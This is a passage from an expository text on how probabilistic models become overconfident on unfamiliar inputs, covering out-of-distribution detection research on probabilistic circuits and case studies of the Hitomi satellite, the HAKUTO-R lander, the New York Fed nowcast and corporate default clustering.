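Chen, Kenney and colleagues developed a test of whether a model of DNA change fits the data. The test groups sites by how often each of the four DNA letters appears across the species, then compares the size of each group with the size the fitted model predicts. On real data, it rejected even the most complex model in standard use, so a biologist who stopped at every rejection might never infer a tree. Rejection also doesn't show which conclusions are wrong, because a model can misdescribe how DNA changes and still identify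 the right tree. Chen, Kenney and colleagues recommend using the test together with the bootstrap, and stating when results come from a rejected model.

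## What do these models report on inputs unlike their training data?

In the coin examples, a model became nearly certain of a false hypothesis only after hundreds of tosses. A single reading far from anything in the training data can have the same effect.

### One strange reading

Suppose a hidden Markov model uses a vibration sensor to infer whether a machine is normal or worn. In training, the readings followed a bell curve with a mean of 0 in the normal state and 1 in the worn state, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The two states are equally probable just before the sensor gives a reading of 10.

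Neither state is a plausible source of this reading. It is ten standard deviations from the normal mean and nine from the worn mean, and a bell curve produces a value nine or more standard deviations from its mean only about twice in $10^{19}$ readings. A loose cable would be a better explanation, but the model has no state for that, so it compares the two states it has:

$$\frac{p(10\mid\text{worn})}{p(10\mid\text{normal})}=\frac{e^{-9^2/2}}{e^{-10^2/2}}=e^{9.5}\approx 13{,}000$$

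The worn state therefore gets a posterior of 99.99%. For any reading $x$, the log odds in favor of the worn state are half the difference between the two squared distances, which is $x-\tfrac12$. They grow without limit as the reading rises above both means, because a bell curve falls by a larger factor with each additional unit of distance from its mean, so being one unit closer makes a larger difference.

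| Reading | Probability of the worn state | Chance of a reading at least this far from the worn mean, if the machine is worn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 100% |
| 2 | 82% | 32% |
| 3 | 92% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 0.006% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.00000000000000002% |

The transition table limits this confidence only slightly. If the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.99 at each step, the odds before a new reading can't exceed 99 to 1. If the loose cable keeps producing readings of 10, each one multiplies those odds by 13,000, and the posterior odds settle at about 1.3 million to 1.

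The conclusion can reverse if the two states have different variances. Suppose the machine does many kinds of job in the normal state, so the standard deviation of its readings there is 2 instead of 1. A reading of 10 is now five standard deviations from the normal mean and still nine from the worn mean. The odds are about 700 billion to 1 that the machine is normal, even though the reading is closer to the worn mean.

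With these settings, the model favors the worn state only for readings between −0.18 and 2.85. Outside that range it favors the normal state, which has the wider curve, and the log odds grow with the square of the distance. The model therefore assigns very strange readings to whichever state had the more variable training data. Here that is the normal state, so such readings produce near-certainty that nothing is wrong. If the worn state had the wider curve, they would at least lead someone to inspect the machine.

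### An incomplete list of diseases

A diagnostic network has the same fault if its list of diseases is incomplete. Suppose a network contains only flu and colds, which are equally common, and the patient has measles. The table gives made-up probabilities for three symptoms, which are independent given the disease.

| Symptom | Flu | Cold | Measles (not in the network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
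| Rash | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| White spots in the mouth | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.7 |

The patient has all three symptoms, and the network gives flu a probability of 90%, entirely because of the fever. The rash and white spots would alarm a doctor, but they are equally rare in both diseases, so their likelihood ratios are 1 and they don't change the posterior. If the network included measles, even at a thousandth of the frequency of flu, measles would be favored over flu by 63 to 1.

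Small differences between the probabilities of rare events can make the posterior even more extreme. If cold patients had a rash with probability 0.002 instead of 0.01, the probability of flu would rise to 98%. The rash would then count as good evidence for flu, although 99% of flu patients don't have one.

A value that never occurred in training can also rule out a disease, because its count is zero. Adding one to every count, as in the earlier word-count example, prevents this, but the smoothing can bias the model toward whichever disease has the fewest records.

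Suppose the training data contain 10,000 patients with a common disease and 100 with a rare one, and a blood test has three possible results, one of which never occurs in the data. After adding one to each count, that result has a probability of 1/10,003 under the common disease and 1/103 under the rare one. The likelihood ratio is 97 in favor of the rare disease, almost enough to cancel the prior odds of 100 to 1 against it. A second such test, also with an unseen result, brings the odds to 94 to 1 in favor of the rare disease, a probability of 99%. Neither result is evidence for the rare disease, but its probabilities are known less precisely, so smoothing gives more probability to unseen results, much as a wider bell curve gives more probability to distant values.

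### Does the probability of the input give a warning?

The denominator in Bayes' theorem, which these models calculate, could reveal that an input is unlike the training data. It is the model's likelihood for the input, which measures how expected the input was under all the hypotheses together. For a continuous reading, this likelihood is a probability density, meaning probability per unit of the scale.

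In the machine example with equal variances, a reading of 0.5 has a density of 0.35 and a reading of 10 has a density of $5\times10^{-19}$, so any sensible alarm threshold would separate them. The diagnostic network gives the measles patient's three symptoms a combined probability of 1 in 200,000, which is also a useful warning. Software that reports only the posterior discards this information.

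But an unusually high likelihood can also be a sign of an unfamiliar input. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, which is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet 100 heads in a row would be strong evidence that something is wrong with the coin. Sequences usually have around 60 heads because there are more than $10^{28}$ ways to get exactly 60 and only one way to get 100.

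Bell curves work the same way. Let $d$ independent readings have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let $r$ be the distance of the whole set from the mean, so that $r^2$ is the sum of the squared readings. The log density is

$$\log p(x)=-\frac d2\log(2\pi)-\frac{r^2}{2}$$

The density is highest at $r=0$, when every reading equals the mean. But each squared reading averages 1, so $r^2$ averages $d$ and the typical distance from the mean is $\sqrt d$. For 100 readings, the distance is between 8.6 and 11.4 in 95% of cases, and the chance that it is below 5 is less than one in ten trillion. As *SCOPED* (2025) explains, nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell at distance $\sqrt d$, where $-\log p(x)$ equals its average value, called the entropy. Samples rarely land near the centre, despite the higher density there, because that region has so little volume.

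If a sensor sticks at the mean, 100 of its readings have a likelihood about $5\times10^{21}$ times that of typical real data, so the fault will never trigger an alarm for low likelihoods. The posterior doesn't reveal the fault either. If a vibration sensor sticks at 0 and the machine stays in its current state with probability 0.99 at each step, the model's probability for the normal state settles at 98.5%, even if the machine wears out in the meantime.

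An alarm for unusually high or low likelihoods would catch this sensor, but it can fail when there are fewer variables. Suppose each of 20 symptoms occurs independently in 10% of patients, and a software fault changes one patient's record to "no" for every symptom. About 12% of real patients have no symptoms, and their records have the same likelihood as the faulty one, so the alarm can't distinguish them.

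The likelihood of a continuous reading also depends on the scale. Suppose the natural logarithm of a signal follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On the log scale, a reading of −3 has a density of 0.004 and a reading of 1 has a density of 0.24, so −3 looks much stranger. On the raw scale, both readings have a density of 0.089. The posterior doesn't depend on the scale, because changing the scale multiplies the likelihood under every hypothesis by the same factor, which cancels.

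### How often does likelihood mislead in practice?

The best-known failures come from neural networks that model images. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) discuss a network that was trained on photographs of animals and vehicles but gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers. Another network, trained on pictures of clothing, gave a completely black image the highest density of any that researchers tried, but never produced such an image when they drew samples from it. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that these networks behave like a bell curve in many dimensions, where the density is highest in a region that samples almost never fall in.

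*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports a related pattern in which simpler images tend to have higher likelihoods. A stuck sensor's output is simple in this sense.

Sometimes the likelihoods of familiar and unfamiliar images are so similar that no test based on likelihood alone can separate them. Nalisnick and colleagues gave images of letters to a network trained on images of clothing. Their test for unusually high or low likelihoods rejected only 1% of batches of ten letters, but it had rejected every batch of ten handwritten digits. A test that also compared the images themselves rejected all the batches of letters. The images therefore contained the necessary information, but the network lost it by reducing each image to one number. With a different type of network, the likelihood test rejected 99% of batches of just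 two letters, so the result depends on the model as well as the data.

Failures of this kind seem much less common for tables of measurements, which are closer to the usual data of Bayesian networks. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) tested likelihoods from normalizing flows, a type of neural network that calculates exact densities, on 47 tables. On average, a normal record had a higher likelihood than an anomalous one in 86% of pairs, the best result among the 14 methods compared. By contrast, the paper cites a test in which a flow trained on images of animals and vehicles gave an image of a house number the higher likelihood in about 94% of pairs.

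They attribute the difference to the number of variables and the correlations between them. Most of the tables had fewer than 100 columns, while a small colour photograph has 3,072 numbers, and neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. This fits the calculation for the bell curve, in which the density at the centre exceeds the typical density by a factor of $e^{d/2}$. With $d = 10$ variables, that factor is only about 150.

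Two features of the study make its result look better than a user should expect. Kim and colleagues count a failure as "counterintuitive" only if most competing methods do clearly better. On a table about yeast, anomalies had higher likelihood than normal data more than half the time, but this didn't count because most of the other methods also did worse than guessing. Kim and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its average performance on the test tables, which contained labelled anomalies that someone preparing for an unforeseen change wouldn't have. Still, the results are good evidence that likelihood is worth checking when there are few variables.

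### Tests on probabilistic circuits

Probabilistic circuits provide a more direct test of models like Bayesian networks. A circuit combines simple distributions of single variables through product nodes and sum nodes. A product node multiplies distributions of different variables, which treats the variables as independent, and a sum node takes a weighted average of distributions of the same variables. Naive Bayes is a small circuit that multiplies the symptom probabilities for each disease and then takes a weighted average of the products. Larger circuits have many layers of both kinds of node.

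Circuits can exactly calculate many probabilities that other large models can only approximate, and researchers had often assumed that this made them well calibrated on unfamiliar inputs. Ventola, Braun and colleagues tested that assumption in *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know* (2023). They trained a circuit to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers, then gave it photographs from three other collections, which showed various scenes and objects such as cars and sofas that fit none of its categories.

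To decide whether to reject an image, they used the entropy of the posterior over the digits:

$$-\sum_c p(y_c\mid x)\log p(y_c\mid x)$$

The entropy of the posterior is zero when one digit has all the probability and highest when all ten are equally probable. At the threshold that accepted 95% of the house numbers, the circuit rejected only 24% of the images in LSUN, a collection of scenes. The other 76% had posteriors concentrated enough to be accepted as digits. The plain circuit did best at a threshold of 0.05, which corresponds to about 99% for one digit and 1% for another. At that threshold, it still accepted 21.8% of the scenes and wrongly rejected 28.7% of the house numbers.

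Ventola and colleagues proposed a correction based on dropout, a technique from neural networks. Dropout removes connections at random and measures how much the output changes. Repeating this 100 times is slow, but in a circuit one can calculate the mean and variance directly. If each connection into a sum node survives with probability $q$ and disappears with probability $p=1-q$, then for components $N_i$ with weights $w_i$ and no correlation between them,

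$$\text{E}[S]=q\sum_i w_i\,\text{E}[N_i],\qquad \text{Var}[S]=q\sum_i w_i^2\big(\text{Var}[N_i]+p\,\text{E}[N_i]^2\big)$$

Similar formulas pass the mean and variance through the product nodes to the final posterior. Ventola and colleagues call the method tractable dropout inference.

For example, suppose a sum node has two components with equal weights, and $p$ is 0.1. If both components give the input a probability of 0.2, the standard deviation is 24% of the mean. If one gives 0.4 and the other zero, the mean is the same but the standard deviation rises to 33% of it. The method therefore measures how much the answer depends on a few connections, which is only indirectly related to how unfamiliar the input is.

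The correction made a large difference. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images rejected, averaged over all thresholds, as a percentage.

| Model | CIFAR-100 (objects) | CINIC (objects) | LSUN (scenes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
| Circuit with the dropout formulas | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit with 100 random dropout runs | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |
| Simple neural network | 56.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
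| LeNet, an early image-recognition network | 17.1 | 15.6 | 2.6 |

These percentages leave out familiar images that the model wrongly rejects, so a model that reported high uncertainty for every image would score well. The error rates at particular thresholds are better evidence. With the correction and a threshold of 0.6, the circuit wrongly accepted 10.2% of the scenes and wrongly rejected 13.2% of the house numbers. Both error rates were about half those of the plain circuit at its best threshold.

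Ventola and colleagues also tested gradual changes. They trained a circuit on handwritten digits and rotated the test digits from 0 to 90 degrees in 5-degree steps. With dropout, the entropy started rising at smaller angles and reached much higher values, while accuracy stayed the same. In a third experiment, they applied 15 kinds of corruption to the house numbers, such as noise, frost and changes in brightness, each at five levels of severity. The corrected circuit's entropy rose as the corruption got worse. It also kept more of its accuracy than the plain circuit under noise and elastic distortion.

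The correction wouldn't help in the machine example, where the odds for a reading of 10 would still be 13,000 to 1. Each state there has a single bell curve, so there are no mixture connections to remove, and the basic method assigns no variance to the distributions at the bottom of a circuit. A builder can add variance to those distributions by hand, but has to decide how much.

ICLR Blogposts' *Probabilistic Circuits for Uncertainty Quantification* gives one reason why exact calculation doesn't produce reliable posteriors. Training usually maximises the joint probability of the inputs and the labels. When an image has thousands of pixel values and one label, the label contributes little to this objective, so a circuit can fit the data well while its label probabilities are badly calibrated.

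### Later tests

Ventola and colleagues set their threshold on the posterior, so they did not test whether the likelihood of the images would have given a better warning. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika, Vidhya and Krishnan, 2026) compares several warnings on the same circuits. Most of its tests use hidden Chow–Liu trees, which are closely related to hidden Markov models, but their hidden variables form a branching tree instead of a chain. The results are therefore more relevant to ordinary graphical models than most research on images is.

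They trained each circuit on one class of a dataset and tested it on the other classes as unfamiliar data. For example, they trained a circuit on records from healthy motors and tested it on records from faulty ones. They set every method to give false alarms 5% of the time if the circuit was exactly right. The table gives averages over five datasets. The last two columns show results for a method proposed by Bhumika and colleagues, which compares probabilities at many nodes inside the circuit instead of only the final likelihood.

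| Records per batch | Likelihood: caught | Likelihood: false alarms | Dropout: caught | Dropout: false alarms | Many nodes: caught | Many nodes: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 5% | 9% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 10 | 28% | 5% | 28% | 6% | 72% | 7% |
| 100 | 54% | 7% | 54% | 7% | 99% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 45% | 79% | 43% | 100% | 18% |

None of the methods worked well on single records. Using the likelihood detected 9% of unfamiliar records, compared with 5% for random alarms. This is partly because single records can be hard to tell apart. In one dataset, which divides people by whether they earn more than $50,000, one person's record often fits both groups. On small, coarse images of handwritten digits, using the likelihood detected 50% of unfamiliar images tested one at a time, with false alarms for 8% of familiar ones.

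Dropout did no better than the likelihood, which suggests that the large gains on photographs may not carry over to other uses. This comparison doesn't refute the 2023 results, because Ventola and colleagues designed the method for posteriors over several classes, and Bhumika and colleagues had to adapt it to circuits trained on one class.

The false alarms in large batches are a sign that the circuit is misspecified. When Bhumika and colleagues drew the batches from the circuit itself, false alarms stayed near 5% at every size. With real data from the familiar class, they rose to 45% for the likelihood, because 1,000 records are enough to detect the circuit's slight errors even when the data have not shifted. The new method was less sensitive to these errors on the five datasets, but its false alarm rate reached 82% on full-size images of digits. Its advantage in small batches is also uncertain,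 because the preprint gives its average detection rate for batches of ten as 72% in one table and 37% in another, which compares versions of the method.

*Membership Circuits*, by Wittelsbach, Skryagin and colleagues, uses a circuit to calculate exact p-values, which measure how often data from the model would be at least as extreme as a given input. *PeTeR* (2026) describes how to adjust a trained circuit, without the original training data, so that it performs well on every distribution within a chosen distance of the one it learned. This protects only against shifts up to that distance, so someone must decide in advance how large a shift to expect.

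For hidden Markov models, the closest tests use the likelihood of whole sequences. *A comparative evaluation of novelty detection algorithms for discrete sequences* (2019) includes a method that scores novelty by a sequence's normalised likelihood. *Contextual Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Sequences* (2021) uses a hidden Markov model as a baseline for finding unusual sequences of user actions, and calculates its false alarm rate on sequences drawn from the model itself. Bhumika and colleagues' results suggest that the false alarm rate on real sequences could be much higher. Neither score measures whether the posterior over the hidden states is too confident, so the evidence for that fault in ordinary hidden Markov models and Bayesian networks comes more from calculations like those above than from experiments like Ventola and colleagues'.

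A score for a whole sequence can also hide one strange reading. In a record of 1,000 readings from the vibration sensor, a single reading nine standard deviations from its state's mean lowers the total log likelihood by about 40. The total normally varies with a standard deviation of about 22, so the record looks only slightly unusual, even though the model assigned a probability near 1 to one machine state at that reading.

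## What happened when deployed systems met unmodelled conditions?

In most of the tests described so far, a researcher knew what had changed and could compare the model's output with the right answer. People who depend on a model often learn that conditions have changed only when something fails. Two spacecraft failed after their software rejected correct sensor readings. The damage from an economic forecasting model and several models of corporate default was less visible, but their records make it possible to measure how wrong their stated confidence was.

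### The loss of Hitomi

Japan's space agency, JAXA, launched the X-ray astronomy satellite Hitomi on 17 February 2016 and lost it on 26 March. The agency's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) reconstructs the loss from telemetry and simulations.

The Hitomi satellite had to determine which way it was facing to within 3 arcseconds (3/3,600 of a degree) on two of its axes. Its gyroscopes took 32 readings a second of how fast it was turning, and adding these up gave its direction. But a gyroscope has a bias, meaning it shows a small rate of turn even when the satellite is still, and the resulting error in direction grows with time. A star tracker, which works out direction from the positions of stars, supplied a correction four times a second. A Kalman filter combined the two sensors' measurements and estimated the bias, so that the gyroscopes alone could track Hitomi's direction when the Earth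 blocked the star tracker's view.

After each turn to a new target, the software reset this filter. The engineers had chosen a high gain for the period just after a reset, because a quick estimate left astronomers more time to observe. A high gain lets the first few star readings, including their errors, change the estimated bias a lot. JAXA notes that the estimate had also jumped after earlier resets, but continuous star readings soon corrected it.

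A simplified calculation shows how much the rate estimate depended on a continued supply of star tracker readings. The tracker was accurate to 8.8 arcseconds, and one arcsecond per second equals one degree per hour. If the errors are independent, a rate calculated from two readings a quarter of a second apart has a typical error of 50 degrees per hour. Fitting a line through one second of readings reduces this to 11 degrees per hour, and ten seconds reduces it to less than 0.5. Hitomi's actual filter was more complicated, but any filter that starts this way needs the readings to continue for a while.

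On 26 March they stopped. The table gives the sequence in Japanese time.

| Time | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 03:02–03:13 | All systems are normal during a pass over Japan | Telemetry |
| 03:22 | Hitomi finishes turning to a new target | Flight plan |
| 04:10 | The star tracker starts tracking and the filter resets | Estimate from telemetry |
| 04:10–04:14 | The star tracker stops tracking and searches for stars again | Estimate from telemetry |
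| From 04:14 | The star tracker works, but the software rejects its readings | Estimate (time), telemetry (rejection) |
| 05:49–06:02 | The estimated bias is stuck at 21.7 degrees per hour and power is low | Telemetry |
| 09:52–10:04 | The wheels that turn the satellite are near their limit | Telemetry |
| 10:06–10:10 | Hitomi switches to its thrusters | Simulation |
| About 10:37 | Hitomi breaks up | Estimate from the paths of the debris |

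The true bias was about 0.3 degrees per hour, but the estimate was stuck at 21.7. The control system therefore calculated that the motionless satellite was rotating and used the wheels to stop the supposed rotation, which set Hitomi turning at about 22 degrees per hour. The filter's estimates now showed the satellite stationary and pointing at its target.

The star tracker could have corrected this error when it resumed tracking, but the software had a gate that rejected any star reading more than 1 degree from the estimated direction. An error of 21.7 degrees per hour produces a 1-degree gap in 2.8 minutes, and the interruption may have lasted up to four minutes. The gap then kept growing because the software rejected the readings that would have closed it. If Hitomi had survived, the estimate and the readings might not have agreed again until the spacecraft had turned a full circle, after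 about 16 hours.

JAXA says it used the gate because star trackers occasionally produce bad readings and the gyroscopes were accurate enough to use without them for a time. The second reason holds only if the estimated bias is good, which is least likely just after a reset. The limit also stayed at 1 degree however uncertain the estimate was. If the readings had stopped after one second, when the bias in the simplified calculation has a standard deviation of 11 degrees per hour, the direction would have a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees four minutes later. The gate would then reject a reading 1.4 degrees from the estimate, although a gap of two standard deviations is no reason to suspect the star tracker.

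Hitomi also had a sun sensor that could have revealed the rotation. In normal operation, the satellite kept its solar panels within 30 degrees of the sun, but the accurate part of the sensor's view covered only 20 degrees. The project team worried that using the sensor would trigger unnecessary safety shutdowns and interrupt observations. The software instead calculated the sun's position from the filter's estimate of the satellite's orientation, so an error in that estimate could not set off the alarm.

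The designers had considered and rejected two other automatic alarms, one for a long run of unused star readings and one for the sun leaving a 41-degree field. The sun would have left that field in under two hours if it started at the centre, long before the wheels reached their limit. The designers expected operators on the ground to watch the count of unused readings instead, but the operators didn't receive clear enough instructions. Hitomi passed over ground stations in Spain and Australia three times while it was rotating, and the telemetry showed the low power and odd temperatures, but the operators were using those passes only to measure the satellite's distance.

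The rotation alone would probably not have destroyed Hitomi, since 22 degrees per hour is slower than a clock's hour hand. An unrelated mistake caused the fast rotation that broke it up. The wheels had been absorbing momentum, and the magnetic devices that should have removed it didn't work properly because they relied on the wrong direction. When the wheels reached their limit, Hitomi switched to a safe mode that uses thrusters to find the sun.

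Four weeks earlier, an operator had prepared new thruster settings by copying numbers from one program into another. The second program needed negative numbers entered as positive ones, but the operator was doing this job for the first time and had no manual. Nobody ran the simulation that would have revealed the error. With these settings, the thrusters sped up the rotation instead of stopping it. JAXA calculated that the solar panels would break off at a rotation speed of about 150 degrees per second, roughly 25,000 times the speed that the filter's error had caused.

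The engineers knew about the jump in the estimated bias before launch. A review committee confirmed it and later decided not to readjust the filter, though not all members agreed. The star tracker had also already lost its readings 19 times since launch. Four of those losses probably had the same cause as the one on 26 March, a shortage of bright stars. Each weakness was tolerable alone, but the design didn't allow for an interruption in the readings within moments of a reset.

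### A lunar lander and a crater rim

The Japanese company ispace lost its HAKUTO-R lander in April 2023 after a similar rejection. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the lander started its descent from about 100 kilometres above the Moon. SpaceNews reports that the altitude calculated from the lander's motion sensors at first agreed with the laser rangefinder's reading.

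The lander crossed the rim of Atlas Crater, where the ground drops by about 3 kilometres. The measured altitude correctly rose by the same amount, but the software treated the sudden gap between measurement and estimate as a sensor fault and ignored the rangefinder from then on. When the estimated altitude reached zero, the lander was still about 5 kilometres up. The drop at the rim accounts for only 3 of those 5 kilometres. Motion sensor errors, which went uncorrected once the software ignored the rangefinder, may have caused the rest.

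The lander kept descending at about 1 metre per second, and at that speed the remaining descent would have taken 83 minutes. It ran out of fuel and fell. A 5-kilometre fall in the Moon's gravity ends at about 127 metres per second, which is consistent with the speed of over 100 metres per second that SpaceNews reported.

ispace had originally planned to land on Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. It changed the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, and its later simulations didn't adequately represent the terrain on the new route. On a plain, a sudden jump of 3 kilometres in measured altitude would almost certainly be a fault. Near a crater rim it can be correct, so the change of site turned a sensible rule into a dangerous one.

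This accident is evidence more about gates than about Kalman filters. ispace describes a "filter function" that rejects measurements far from the lander's estimate, but doesn't say that the lander used a Kalman filter. "Filter" here refers to removing bad readings, which software can do with any estimation method.

Both inquiries explain in detail how a gate can exclude a working sensor, but neither can show how often this happens. Agencies and companies investigate losses, but nobody writes a report when a gate correctly discards a faulty reading and the mission continues. Two lost spacecraft are therefore not enough to estimate a failure rate or to conclude that spacecraft without gates would be safer. Estimating how badly calibrated a model is requires a record of its good results as well as its bad ones.

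### An economic model in the pandemic

The New York Fed's Staff Nowcast has such a record. It estimates the current quarter's growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, before official figures are available. Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, describe it as a dynamic factor model, which explains many economic series by a few hidden factors:

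$$y_t=\mu+\iota g_t+\Lambda f_t+e_t$$

$y_t$ contains the observed series, such as employment and retail sales, and $\mu$ contains their averages. $g_t$ is the long-run growth trend, and $\iota$ specifies which series it affects. $f_t$ contains the hidden factors, $\Lambda$ gives each series' sensitivity to them, and $e_t$ is the part of each series that the factors don't explain. The model treats these unexplained parts as independent of each other, so the series are conditionally independent given the factors.

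When new data arrive, the New York Fed's nowcasting model compares them with its predictions and adjusts the growth estimate by the difference times a weight. In Kalman-filter terms, the difference is the innovation and the weight is the gain. SWFI's *FRBNY Suspends Nowcast Reporting Due to Volatility in Data* says that the original model, launched in 2016, used Kalman-filtering techniques.

The New York Fed stopped publishing the nowcast in September 2021. It blamed uncertainty about the pandemic and the resulting volatility in the data, according to a statement quoted in investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model* (2021).

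A fixed variance can't describe both ordinary quarters and a pandemic. Suppose growth normally has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and a record contains 60 normal quarters and two that are 33 points from the average. Fitting one variance to all 62 gives a standard deviation of 6.2 points. That is about three times the normal value, yet the two extreme quarters are still more than five standard deviations from the average.

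Almuzara and colleagues therefore let the size of the shocks change. For each factor, the variance follows

$$\ln\sigma_t^2=\ln\sigma_{t-1}^2+\gamma\,\upsilon_t$$

where $\upsilon_t$ is random and $\gamma$ sets how fast the variance can change. The model can now infer from a series of large innovations that the noise has grown, which a standard Kalman filter can't do. If the surprises are confined to one series, it raises the variance of that series, and if they affect related series together, it raises the variance of their common factor. It can also treat a single shock as an outlier, two to five times its usual size. Finally, the designers added a COVID factor that is active only from March to September 2020.

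They then reconstructed what this model would have estimated in earlier years, using only the data available each week. The table shows the final estimates for three quarters, with 68% intervals calculated from the reported widths, assuming each interval is centred on its estimate. All figures are annualised, so they show the percentage by which GDP would change if the quarter's pace lasted a year.

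| Quarter | Final estimate | 68% interval | First official figure | Third official figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2009 | 2.5 | 1.2 to 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| April–June 2020 | −36.6 | −38.0 to −35.2 | −32.9 | −31.4 |
| July–September 2020 | 24.9 | 23.6 to 26.3 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

The interval for 2009 contains both official figures. The estimate for the second quarter of 2020 misses the first official figure by 2.6 times the interval's half-width, and the estimate for the third quarter misses it by six times. If errors followed a bell curve of the stated width, a miss as large as the third quarter's would occur about once in a billion quarters.

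The estimates were worse during the second quarter. In early May, after data showed the loss of about 20 million jobs, the reconstructed estimate fell to −143.1%. GDP can't fall by more than 100%, but a linear model with Gaussian noise has no such limit. The widest 68% interval reported for that quarter was 6.5 points wide, so the interval in early May probably contained only impossible values. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, acknowledges that the intervals stayed "relatively tight" despite the large swings.

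Almuzara and colleagues regard the results as a sign of the model's flexibility, and it got the direction and rough size of both the collapse and the recovery right. But its intervals were still far too narrow, even though its designers already knew about the pandemic and had given it a factor for those exact months. Two extreme quarters are too few to estimate coverage, and they don't measure the overconfidence of the suspended model, which had a different design.

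Errors remained larger than before the pandemic even after the worst quarters. The mean squared error of the final estimates, measured against the first official figures, was 1.3 before the pandemic and 7.7 from late 2020 to early 2023, so the typical error rose from 1.1 points to 2.8. The New York Fed resumed publication in September 2023 (New York Fed, 2023), and its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)* page lists an edition from 7 August 2026.

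### Corporate defaults in clusters

Banks rely on conditional independence when they estimate how many borrowers might fail together. A standard model gives each company a default rate that depends on observed factors, such as its debts and the state of the stock market. It treats defaults as independent given these factors, so in the model companies tend to fail in the same years only because the factors affect many of them at once.

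Das, Duffie and colleagues (2007), in *Common Failings*, tested this assumption on 2,770 American companies outside the financial sector, 495 of which defaulted between 1979 and 2004. They used the default rate

$$\lambda_i(t)=e^{\beta_0+\beta_1X_{i1}(t)+\beta_2X_{i2}(t)+\gamma_1Y_1(t)+\gamma_2Y_2(t)}$$

For company $i$, $X_{i1}$ measures how far its assets exceed its debts and $X_{i2}$ is its stock return over the past year. $Y_1$ is a short-term interest rate and $Y_2$ is the whole stock market's return over the past year. The other letters are coefficients fitted to the data.

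The test divides the 25 years into periods so that the model's default rates, added up over all surviving companies, give an expected total of $c$ defaults in each period. Periods are therefore short in a recession and long in a boom. If the rates are right and defaults are independent given the factors, the number of defaults in each period follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean.

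The actual variance was larger. The last column of the table gives the variance expected if a hidden factor moved all default rates up and down together with a standard deviation of 32%. This variance is $c+0.1c^2$, because the shared movements add a term proportional to the square of the expected number $c$.

| Expected defaults per period | Variance if independent | Actual variance | Variance with a hidden factor |
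|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.8 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 10.4 | 9.7 |
| 8 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 20.1 | 20.1 |

The model predicted 471 defaults and 495 occurred, so checking only the average would have revealed little error. But the number of defaults in the longest periods had twice the variance that the model implied.

This matters most for rare, large losses. Das and colleagues note that banks hold enough capital to survive defaults at confidence levels such as 99.9%. When ten defaults are expected, the probability of 22 or more is 0.07% under the independent model. If the variance is 20 and the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for counts that vary too much to be Poisson, the probability is 1.5%, about 21 times as high. There were only 46 periods of this length, too few to show the shape of the extreme tail.

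The excess variance doesn't prove that defaults depend on each other given the factors. Das and colleagues point out that the model would also fail their test if its default rates were wrong, for example because it left out an observable factor. They found mild evidence that growth in industrial production was missing from the model, but adding it didn't remove the excess.

Kramer and Löffler (2010), in *Corporate bond defaults are consistent with conditional independence*, repeated the tests on similar data, covering 2,760 companies and 414 defaults, with two changes. They allowed for defaults bunching around the 1st and 15th of the month, when many bonds pay interest, and they estimated each month's rates only from the previous five years, as a bank would have had to do at the time. With both changes, most of the tests no longer rejected independence. Kramer and Löffler attribute the one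 exception to default rates that were too high overall. They report that Lando and Nielsen reached a similar result by adding other economic variables.

Bunching within a month should matter most in the shortest periods, and the shortest periods in the table do have more variance than the hidden factor predicts. Bunching is a less convincing explanation for the longest periods, where the excess variance was greatest. The five-year window may matter more there. If the relation between the factors and default changes over time, a model with fixed coefficients will predict too few defaults for years and then too many, which looks like clustering. The forecasts are overconfident under either explanation, but in this one the false assumption is stationarity rather than conditional independence.

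A window that moves every month can follow such changes after they begin, but a bank estimating its possible losses over the next five years must also allow for changes that haven't happened yet. Duffie, Eckner and colleagues (2009) did this in *Frailty Correlated Default* by adding a hidden factor that varies over time and affects every company's default rate. Their model uses Bayes' theorem to update its estimate of this factor when there are more or fewer defaults than the observed factors imply.

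Duffie and colleagues applied their default model, with and without a hidden factor, to the 1,813 companies in their data that were active at the start of 1998. Over the next five years, 195 of them defaulted. With the hidden factor, the model gave a 5% chance of more than 216 defaults and a 1% chance of more than 265, so 195 was high but not extraordinary. Without it, the model gave a negligible probability of 195 or more. They also found that conventional estimates of extreme losses on typical test portfolios were too low by a factor of about ten.

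The model with the hidden factor did better in the comparison, but it was fitted to data through 2004, which include the years it predicts, so this was not a true forecast. The average default rate was roughly twice as high at the factor's highest point as at its lowest. The factor's future movements and uncertainty about its current level have comparable effects on the forecast, and a model without the factor accounts for neither.

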